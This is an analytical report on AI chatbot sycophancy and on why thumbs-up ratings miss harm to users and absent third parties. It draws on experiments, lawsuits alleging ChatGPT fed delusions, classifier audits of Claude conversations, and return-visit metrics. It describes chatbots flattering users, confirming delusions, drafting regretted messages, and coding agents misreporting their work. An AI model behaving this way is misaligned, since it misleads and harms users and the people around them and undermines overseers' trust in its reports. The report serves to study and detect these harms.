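Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the main study of this problem, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science*. They first used 11,587 messages from three collections to measure how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

| Messages | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models, on average |
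|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest actions | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

In summary, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points, since a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The table's 87 per cent depends on the same interpretation. The statements in the third collection include a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submit it.

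In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) based their percentages only on replies that plainly endorsed the user or plainly did not. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice. When the researchers also counted the vaguer replies, the models still endorsed users far more than people did. For the Reddit posts, the models had to give a verdict without explaining it, and they might have been more balanced if they could have written a paragraph. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so they do not describe the chatbots of late 2026.

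### What flattery did to people in a dispute

The experiments on people have held up better over time because the researchers controlled how flattering the replies were. They recruited 2,405 people in the United States for three studies. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten version that agreed with the Reddit users, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute.

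In the third study, 800 people each had an eight-turn conversation with GPT-4o about a real conflict of their own, such as having excluded someone. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The supportive version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the reply and said whether they would use the adviser again for similar questions. The table shows the estimated effect of a supportive reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

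| | First imagined study (804 people) | Second imagined study (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, participants who talked to the supportive model were 25 per cent more convinced they were right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends than those who talked to the other version. They also rated the quality of its replies 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more inclined to come back. A developer choosing between the two versions by ratings and return visits would have picked the one that made people less willing to make amends.

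The spread of answers in the live study suggests how large a trial a developer would need. If every user has just discussed a conflict, the usual formula for averages gives about 150 users in each arm to detect the supportive model's advantage in rated quality, and about 240 to detect the loss of willingness to repair. The second effect is not much harder to detect than the first, but the developer has to ask users about their willingness to repair.

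Changing the chatbot's tone or labelling it more clearly as AI would probably not help. The first imagined-scenario study also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. Neither significantly changed how convinced participants were that they were right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, though they trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI. Participants also described the supportive and critical advisers as objective equally often, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. The supportive replies probably had their effects partly because they were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

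### From intentions to behaviour

Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, minutes after a single conversation. They did not contact the other people in the disputes, so the study cannot show whether those people received fewer apologies or felt worse as a result.

The messages that participants wrote in the imagined disputes are the closest evidence of behaviour. Three-quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read a supportive one. But it is easier to apologise to an invented person than to a real one. If only half of the apologies in each group would have been sent in a real dispute, the gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to 12 or 13.

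Most participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues said weeks later that they had followed the chatbot's advice, which gives some reason to take the intentions seriously. However, participants in the live study discussed past conflicts, some of which may have been settled long before.

A more serious weakness is that the study lacked a group that received a neutral reply or no reply. The critical model told people they had behaved badly, so part of the gap may come from criticism making them more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral group is hard to construct because people often read a neutral reply as agreement. The missing comparison matters less to a company choosing between two versions of a chatbot, which only needs to know which version leaves people more willing to make amends.

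Greater willingness to apologise is not always better. Other people had already judged the Reddit disputes, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants were presumably in the right, and the critical model told them otherwise. A woman who has just left a controlling partner should not come away from a chatbot more willing to apologise to him. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can please its users while changing how they treat an absent person, but not that every such change is harmful.

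### One side of the story

Even a chatbot that never flattered anyone would hear only one side. In one dilemma that Cheng and colleagues used, a user asks whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. This user at least admitted what he had done, as did the Reddit posters whom other users condemned based on what they had written. But if a husband complains that his wife has become cold and leaves out that he lost their savings, neither a chatbot nor an expert reading the conversation could see the problem.

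The endorsement rates therefore come from the easier cases. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, also found distorted judgements of absent people in ordinary use. If an update made a chatbot quicker to call an absent partner selfish or manipulative, many users would feel understood, while the partner would notice only that arguments were harder to end.

Users send other people text that a chatbot wrote. Cheng began the research after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts, according to the Stanford article. The sender can judge whether such a text is clear and kind before sending it, so a thumbs-up is some evidence of its quality. But the recipient may find it evasive, or may recognise the AI's style and feel insulted, and has no way to tell the developer. Each of these harms is small and unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, so a company would need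 some other reason to look for them.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Police say that in early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. That December her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft over her death. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that it was the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

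Soelberg had posted several hours of video on YouTube in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. In them, the chatbot told him that he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and said that he had been chosen for a divine purpose. The public conversations do not mention killing his mother or himself.

The remaining claims are allegations by Adams's estate. It says ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother was watching him, fostered his emotional dependence and never suggested that he see a mental health professional. The estate blames the design of GPT-4o and claims OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week in 2024 to release the model a day before Google's. It also says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full conversations. OpenAI did not address the merits. It called the case "incredibly heartbreaking", said it would review the filings,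 and listed safety improvements such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models. Microsoft did not immediately comment.

Soelberg's own estate brought a separate federal suit about three weeks later. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause it because the state case covered the same events. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He wrote that whether the model encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. The ruling let both cases continue without deciding what caused either death.

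Causation will be hard to establish. Even Adams's estate describes Soelberg as already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o, and the federal complaint mentions a divorce and a struggle with alcohol. It is also unclear from the public record whether a particular update made things worse, because his conversations lasted for months and OpenAI changed the model repeatedly in that period. Whatever the cause, his ratings could have revealed little. Soelberg and the chatbot professed love for each other, and he was proud enough of the conversations to publish them. His mother never used ChatGPT and, according to her estate, did not know what it was telling him.

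### Other cases in which the victim was not the user

In April 2026 a woman suing under the name Jane Doe alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him write false, clinical-style reports describing her as abusive and dangerous. He sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). She argues that without the chatbot he could not have produced such long and authoritative-looking reports so quickly. If that is true, an improvement in fluency, which raises ratings elsewhere, made the harassment worse.

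OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the filing, had suspended the relevant accounts and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that a judge then ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May. The temporary order, made at an emergency hearing, did not settle whether her allegations were true.

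OpenAI also faces claims over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss one suit, arguing that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the wife of a man killed there disputes the company's free speech defense under the First Amendment. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that the chatbot encouraged a North Carolina woman's false beliefs about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

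The number of lawsuits does not measure how often chatbots cause harm. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on one day in October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that they shared lawyers and that large parts of their complaints were identical. Lawsuits also over-represent deaths and violence, where the damages are large enough to pay for a lawyer, so they provide almost no information about users' partners whom a chatbot has judged unfairly.

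Public incident records can include harm to people who were not users without labelling it that way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to sort press reports about harm from AI systems. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises*, covers dozens of cases, including a murder, but lists only "Consumers" as an affected group. A search for victims who were not users would miss this entry.

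### Signals from people who are not users

Doe alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged her former boyfriend's account for activity involving weapons capable of mass casualties and deactivated it, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. Nearly two months later, she sent the company a notice of abuse identifying him. By her account, OpenAI called the notice "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action against the account. If so, the company had a way for outsiders to complain but mishandled her complaint.

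A useful complaint channel would link each complaint to the account, conversations and chatbot version involved, so that the company could compare versions as well as deal with the individual user. Complaints from outsiders have a great advantage over complaints from users, because users may not complain about an update that flatters them, but the people they mistreat still can.

Complaints from outsiders would miss most of these harms, because most of the people affected do not know that a chatbot played any part. A job applicant whom a chatbot marked down cannot complain about a conversation she has never heard of. If one harmed outsider in ten knew of the chatbot and one in ten of those complained, the company would hear of only 1 per cent of cases. Some complaints would also be malicious, such as those from a hostile former partner trying to get someone's account closed. Staff would have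 to read the conversations before acting, and could not simply show them to the person complaining.

Companies may also have a legal reason not to set up a channel for outsiders to report danger, since such reports would make it harder to plead ignorance. OpenAI's defence in the Florida case is that it could not have known, whereas Doe's case depends on the claim that it did. Courts or legislators could remove that incentive by requiring such a channel.

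Families are better placed than strangers to notice that something is wrong, because they see the user every day. After Adams's death, her grandson Erik Soelberg said that ChatGPT had "pushed forward my father's darkest delusions" and isolated him, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft face suit over woman's murder by ChatGPT-using son* (2025). A family that reported such a change months earlier would give a developer information that the user's own messages might not, since the people who wrote to Altman in March 2025 were delighted with what was happening to them. But relatives often know only that someone is spending hours on a chatbot, and they may blame it for an illness that had other causes, so their reports are better for deciding which conversations to examine than for measuring harm.

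These channels would not detect an apology that was never made. To detect that, researchers would have to ask both people in a relationship. They could recruit pairs, such as couples or siblings, and randomly assign one member of each pair to the old or new version of a chatbot. Some weeks later, they could ask the other member whether the two had quarrelled, made up or stopped speaking. The second person would need to stay out of the trial or use the same version as the first, to prevent interference between the groups.

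Cheng and colleagues' live study gives a rough idea of the sample size needed. If the other person felt the whole effect on willingness to repair, about 240 pairs per version would be enough. If that person felt only a third of that effect, it would take nine times as many, or roughly 2,200. Five-minute interviews with the other person in each pair would then cost about £6,500 for both versions at the £18 an hour that Luettgau and colleagues paid, though recruiting pairs willing to discuss each other would raise the cost.

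A cheaper check, which developers could run before every release, is to audit how often a model endorses users' behaviour. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require such audits. By the formula for comparing two proportions, running the 2,000 Reddit posts through the old and new versions would reliably detect a rise of 4 to 5 percentage points from the 51 per cent endorsement rate they found. The audit could warn a developer that an update takes the user's side more often, but only the people on the other side of a dispute could say how that had harmed them.

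## Ratings and transcripts from deployed chatbots

Reddit posts are only a stand-in for what people tell a chatbot in private. Developers have the actual conversations, but far too many for staff to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. Companies therefore use classifiers, in this case language models given written instructions for spotting signs of a particular harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group ran classifiers over 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They also ran them over about 500,000 more that users had rated, which let them check how users rated the conversations that looked harmful.

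### What the classifiers looked for

The researchers call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values, they measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation pushes the user in one of these directions. A conversation can have this potential without harming anyone.

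The man whose sister made a remark at dinner could encounter all three forms. A claim about what she was thinking counts as a claim about reality because it is either true or false. The moderate and severe rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Form | What the chatbot might do | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | State as fact that his sister meant to insult him | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
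| Value judgement distortion | Pronounce her toxic, a verdict he adopts as his own | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | Write the message that breaks off contact, which he sends unchanged | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The researchers drew their 1.5 million conversations at random from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those that were plainly technical or where the user had malicious aims, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each from none to severe. For reality distortion, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counts as mild and confirming a delusion counts as severe. Software grouped and summarised the results, so no researcher read anyone's conversation.

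Severe cases of each form occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, as did roughly 5 per cent on health and under 1 per cent on software. Software made up some 40 per cent of the conversations, so a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss a large change in conversations on personal topics.

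When Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing with what the user already believed, most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. It seldom invented things. Users usually asked for Claude's judgment ("am I wrong?") and rarely disputed it.

### What the ratings showed

The rated conversations date from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8 per cent of them received a thumbs-up. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than that average.

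The researchers also looked in the text for signs that the harm had actually happened. In the December sample, one group of about fifty users had come to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as that the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Some ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble, and most kept believing the falsehoods. Among the rated conversations, those with signs of an adopted false belief had more thumbs-up than average.

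About fifty other users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and regretted it in the same chat. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." Rated conversations of this kind scored well below average.

The regretful users had seen the consequence and blamed the chatbot for it, so their ratings were close to hindsight ratings. The users who believed the falsehoods had often lost more, but theirs was a welcomed harm because they thought nothing had gone wrong.

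However, the method partly produces the contrast between the two groups. The classifier recognised action distortion largely by expressions of regret, and false beliefs by expressions such as "thank you for saving the day Claude". People who have just written that they regret something will usually give a thumbs down, and people who have just thanked the chatbot will usually give a thumbs up.

The definitions partly explain even the high ratings for disempowerment potential. The instructions for the severe level of reality distortion require that the user rarely or never pushes back, and they count a user who stays critical as unaffected. Someone who argues with the chatbot is therefore less likely to be flagged, and also less likely to be pleased. The comparison would be more convincing if the classifier had judged only the chatbot's side of the conversation.

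Ratings from users who noticed harm could hardly have lowered the averages, because there were so few of them. In the December sample, about one in fifty conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential contained signs that the user had acted and regretted it. If the share is similar among rated conversations, there are about 49 users who noticed no harm, or didn't mention it, for each one who expressed regret. The true number of regrets is certainly higher, because for privacy reasons the researchers could see only single conversations.

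### What the comparison leaves open

Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer to the same question. People who ask whether their partner is manipulating them may be grateful for any attentive reply. Randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues fill part of this gap. They found that supportive replies got higher ratings than critical ones, though the participants were study volunteers, while Claude's users brought their own problems. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion.

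Timing could also explain some of the difference. The researchers compared the flagged conversations with the average for the whole period, but flagged conversations were more common in the later months, when users gave more thumbs-up overall. The effect can't be large, because the highest-rated month was only about four points above the average. Topic is a less likely explanation, since the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area.

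The raters were also self-selected. In August 2025, about 1 per cent of rated conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, about 20 times the rate in the random sample from December. The gap suggests that rated conversations are far from typical, though the samples come from different months and the researchers warn against comparing the two sets of rates directly.

### The rise during 2025

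Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, so a regression in those models is an obvious possible cause.

The researchers did not attribute the increase to the new models, because it built up over several months, whereas a faulty model should cause a sudden jump. Users were also talking more about personal matters, but the rate rose within the riskiest topics too, so this shift can't fully explain the increase. More users showed signs of vulnerability, perhaps because people had grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Better models may also have changed who gives feedback, since people who once pressed thumbs-down on broken code had less to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Anthropic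 adds that sycophantic behaviour had been declining from one generation of its models to the next.

Ratings improved over the same period. The share of thumbs-up was 75.7 per cent in October 2024, fell to 72.8 per cent in December and reached 83.7 per cent in October 2025. Much of this improvement may be real, because the models became better at many things. But a developer who watched only the ratings would not have noticed the other trend.

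The researchers also found that the riskiest topics tended to be most popular in the months when their rates of disempowerment potential were highest. The correlation for mental health was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two quantities that both rise for fourteen months will correlate strongly whatever the reason.

An A/B test in May 2025 that ran the classifiers on both groups could have separated the effect of the new models from changes in the public's habits.

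### Whether training rewards these answers

Developers rarely train a chatbot on thumbs ratings alone. They usually train a preference model on people's choices to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores as a reward. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had a model write 360 conversations, each ending with a request that invited a disempowering answer, such as confirming a claim or making a decision for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, which imitates increasingly strong training. If the preference model had scored disempowering answers higher, their share would have grown with batch size, but it barely changed in either direction.

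This preference model would probably not have made Claude worse in this respect, but it would not have corrected the problem either. Raw user ratings had suggested a stronger preference for such answers. The prompts were artificial, and another company's preference model might behave differently.

One published example raises doubts about what the classifier counts as disempowering. An overwhelmed user who had not eaten by one in the afternoon wrote, "just decide for me". One answer firmly ordered the user to stop work and eat, while another gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first 0.838 and the second −0.139, and the researchers labelled only the first as supporting disempowerment. Many people in that position would want the firm answer, and it seems unlikely to hurt them. The researchers also found cases where identical advice received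 different labels only because one answer included a phrase like "you know best".

### How accurate the labels are

To check the main classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 judgements. The classifier chose the same level in 74 per cent of them and came within one level in 96 per cent. The 96 per cent figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because with only four levels, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases.

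Fifty conversations are also far too few to show whether a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand, which would be enough to double the apparent rate of severe reality distortion. The low ratings for value judgement distortion that had actually happened deserve particular caution, because the researchers had found no clear example to test the classifier for it.

The summaries showed that the classifier for users who treat Claude as an authority had wrongly flagged people who told Claude to call *them* master. The small model used for initial screening discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

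When people label chat messages, they agree with each other only slightly more than a model agrees with them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Gemini 3 Flash then checked 391,562 messages for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be conscious. On 560 messages that the researchers had also labelled, the model's agreement with them was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.61. Better software cannot remove much more of the error when the people who define the categories disagree this often.

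Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. These rates can't be used to pick bad conversations out of ordinary traffic, because the study had no comparison group and, according to the researchers, the features they measured are not unique to delusional conversations. Their model also labelled each message with only three earlier ones as context, too few to follow a belief that grows over several weeks.

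### OpenAI's estimates of users in trouble

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts users instead of conversations. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts its percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
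| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people are counted in more than one row. The figures can't be compared with those for Claude, because a user who has fifty conversations in a week is counted here even if only one of them qualifies.

OpenAI acknowledged that its detection system produces false positives. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, but it did not estimate how many flags were wrong. The count also misses people who hide suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT.

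Another objection is that the estimates don't show whether ChatGPT caused these crises. Platformer compared the estimates with the mental health of the wider population, in which 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. ChatGPT has so many users that large numbers of them would be in crisis even if it never made anyone worse. The estimates are therefore evidence of how many people a careless update could hurt, but not of how many people any update has hurt.

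Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures within six months to a year. Thirteen months later, OpenAI appears not to have done so. OpenAI also warned that its measuring tools would change and that later results might not be comparable with the earlier ones.

The figures on ChatGPT's replies are the most useful for judging an update. Clinicians compared GPT-5 after the October 2025 update with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, and found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies on psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52 per cent fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance. On an automated test of severe symptoms, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 per cent for the August version of GPT-5 to 92 per cent for the updated version. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable in only 71 to 77 per cent of cases, so small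 differences between versions would mean little, but these differences were large.

### Comparing two versions by their transcripts

OpenAI measured sycophancy during the GPT-5 A/B tests, showing that a developer can combine random assignment with automatic labels. By the formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a doubling of severe reality distortion potential from 1 in 1,300 conversations takes only about 30,600 conversations from each version, or somewhat more if some users contribute several. The December study covered almost fifty times that per-version number in a week.

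Ratings would be nearly useless for the same purpose. Suppose conversations with moderate or severe potential rise from 2 to 4 per cent of the total, and users give them a thumbs-up five percentage points more often than other conversations. The overall thumbs-up rate then rises by a tenth of a percentage point, which the developer would see as no change or a tiny improvement.

A classifier's errors matter less in such a comparison than in an estimate of prevalence, as long as its error rates are the same for both versions. In the example below, 700 users per million have a harmful conversation on the old version. The classifier finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users.

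| Per million users | Old version | New version, harm doubles | New version, only false alarms double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed users whom the classifier flags | 630 | 1,260 | 630 |
| Other users whom it flags | 999 | 999 | 1,999 |
| Total flags | 1,629 | 2,259 | 2,629 |

In the second column of figures, flags rise by 39 per cent, which understates the increase in harm but correctly shows that there is one. In the third, flags rise by 61 per cent although nobody is worse off. This could happen if the new version merely wrote "exactly" or "you're absolutely right" more often, since the classifier associates those phrases with flattery. The opposite error is more dangerous. A new version might agree with delusions in calmer language that the classifier misses. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs people to check a random sample of conversations from each version, including some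 that the classifier passed.

Saved transcripts can also be used to test a new version before its release. *DelusionEval* (2026) cut transcripts from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals into 589 conversation histories, gave these to other models, and compared their replies with the original chatbot's. This shows how different models respond at the same point in the same conversation, a comparison the study of Claude's ratings lacked. But the test covers only replies to conversations that have already gone wrong, so it doesn't measure whether a new version would have calmed the user in the first week or started the spiral itself.

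Transcripts are most informative about welcomed harm, because they show the chatbot's agreement whether or not the user minds it. They are much less informative about mistakes that depend on facts outside the chat, such as the terms of the tenant's contract.

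## Users who come back with the same problem

If the tenant returns six weeks later and writes that the landlord is keeping part of her deposit because her notice was too short, she supplies the fact missing from her first conversation. The company can learn from this only if it links the two conversations.

### What people do when an answer fails

When an answer fails, some users ask again. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for automatically improving AI agents' instructions, treats a rephrased question as a sign of dissatisfaction. It treats an abrupt end to the session the same way, along with a sudden change of subject that suggests the user gave up.

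Programmers leave clearer evidence because they run the code they receive. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, call a pasted stack trace (the report a program prints when it crashes) a reliable sign that the agent failed. They call a move to the next feature a strong sign that it succeeded. Nam and colleagues counted a new error as dissatisfaction if the assistant's last suggestion had directly caused it, but marked an error pasted without comment as impossible to judge. Their more cautious approach seems right, since the programmer may have caused the error by changing something afterwards.

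*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines what users wrote after coding agents misreported their work. Of 849 such messages, 40 per cent expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18 per cent in a comparison sample of the same size. The figure was still 31 per cent after the researchers removed each user's first objection. In one case an agent reported that it had fixed a failing check on Windows, and after several more attempts the user wrote "still failing in CI" (the automatic tests that run on each change).

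Other users stop writing. *What sentiment analysis can't see*, a 2026 study of 70,000 support conversations, describes a customer whose neutrally worded message ended "I gave up". Software that judged tone found nothing wrong, but the customer had rated the service 1 out of 5. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that frustrated messages to ChatGPT, such as "thats still wrong", were among the strongest predictors that a user would not continue. Some of the most frustrated users are therefore missing from any count of those who return.

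### Building the signal

A developer begins by grouping sessions by user, which is easy when people log in but unreliable when they don't. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million search requests, relied on IP addresses, which a whole household or office may share.

People also change channels. Intercom sells a customer-service chatbot called Fin and charges for each conversation it resolves, including those in which the customer stops replying. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later reopens the same conversation. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a post on the company's forum, evidueMaker (2026) pointed out that this misses a customer who emails three days later, and disclosed an interest in selling a product to fix it. Another participant explained how to find such customers by exporting the resolved conversations,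 matching them to emails and phone calls by the customer's address or number, flagging any contact within 72 hours and again within seven days, and then reading a sample to see which contacts concern the old problem.

The developer next matches topics. The search study paired about 200,000 queries with the nearest query in time from the same address, had a language model label whether each pair belonged to the same session, and then trained a small classifier to score any pair from 0 to 1. The developer could do the same with conversations several days apart, but a shared topic isn't enough, because someone who asks about notice for a flat and then about notice for a job has two different problems.

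Each matching return then needs a label. The label is "unsolved" if the tenant writes that the landlord has rejected her notice, "follow-on" if she wants help with the letter to the landlord, and "new" if she asks about something else. A language model that reads both conversations can assign these labels, with people checking a sample.

A longer time window for counting returning users catches more failures, but it also includes more unrelated problems, delays the decision about the update, and requires the company to keep conversations linked to a person for longer. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* sets the window at 72 hours without activity, after which an AI check must confirm that the chatbot's response was relevant.

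Finally, the developer compares the versions in an A/B test, keeping each user on one version for the whole window. The developer should divide returns by the number of users assigned to each version, not by the number of questions they asked. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that users change what they ask in response to earlier answers, so two versions soon get different questions. If people learn that the new version is bad at law and stop asking it legal questions, its failure rate per question will fall.

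### Ten thousand users on each version

Suppose a developer assigns 10,000 users to each version, and every user brings one problem and rates the answer.

| Per 10,000 users | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 8,000 | 8,400 |
| Return within seven days for any reason | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| – with the same problem, unsolved | 900 | 1,500 |
| – with the next step of the same task | 1,600 | 1,300 |
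| – with something new | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Thumbs up and no return with the same problem | 7,600 | 7,300 |

The share of users who return with the same problem rises from 9 to 15 per cent, while fewer users return for any other reason. A developer who looked only at the first two rows would release the update, because approval rises from 80 to 84 per cent and the share of users who return rises from 50 to 52 per cent.

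The last row connects each rating with what the user did next. In this hypothetical example, 400 satisfied users of the old version came back with the problem unsolved, compared with 1,100 satisfied users of the new version. The ratings don't show that the answers later failed these additional 700 people.

The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is too large to be plausibly due to chance. By the formula for comparing two proportions, about 460 users on each version would usually be enough to detect it, and 10,000 on each would be enough to detect a rise from 9 to about 10.2 per cent. Labelling errors would narrow the gap but not hide it. If a classifier missed a fifth of the unsolved problems and mistook a tenth of the next steps for unsolved problems, it would count 880 and 1,330 cases instead of 900 and 1,500.

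A change in when conversations end is harder to allow for. The version of Meta's chatbot that Han and colleagues trained most strongly to earn hearts said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its responses, up from 0.72 per cent, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. If it ended a conversation too early, the user might open a new one to finish the task, and the log would show a return even if the answers were no worse. A chatbot that prolonged its conversations would have fewer returns even if its answers were no better, because users would repeat their questions before leaving. The developer therefore has to count repeats within conversations as well as between them.

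The people harmed most may never return. An update that fails more users may show no increase in people coming back with the same problem if it also drives more of them away. An A/B test records how many people in each group stopped using the chatbot, but not why. They may have solved the problem, switched to a rival, or ended up in hospital. Asking a sample of them how things turned out would help to distinguish these cases.

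### Two trials at Alibaba

Randomised trials at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, show that customer ratings and repeat contacts do not always move together. In one, described in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly chosen human support workers received an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's issue and drafted a solution. Chats became shorter and customers rated them higher, but the number of customers who came back with the same issue within three days did not change significantly.

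In the other trial, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent handled standard requests while a worker supervised it. Ratings for those requests fell substantially, but the share of customers who returned with the same issue within seven days changed little. The return rates don't support the conclusions someone might have drawn from ratings alone, that the assistant solved more problems and that the agent solved fewer.

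In the second trial, customers rated only 17 per cent of the 680,676 chats, whereas the company could check after every chat whether the customer came back. They did so after 43 per cent of chats, a share so high that it probably includes many people asking about refunds that had not yet arrived.

Ratings are still useful alongside returns. Ni and colleagues argue that quicker, more pleasant service has value even if it resolves no more problems. Both measures were also needed to find the harm that the average concealed. Among the workers with the best ratings before the trial, the assistant lowered ratings and increased returns, apparently because it disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

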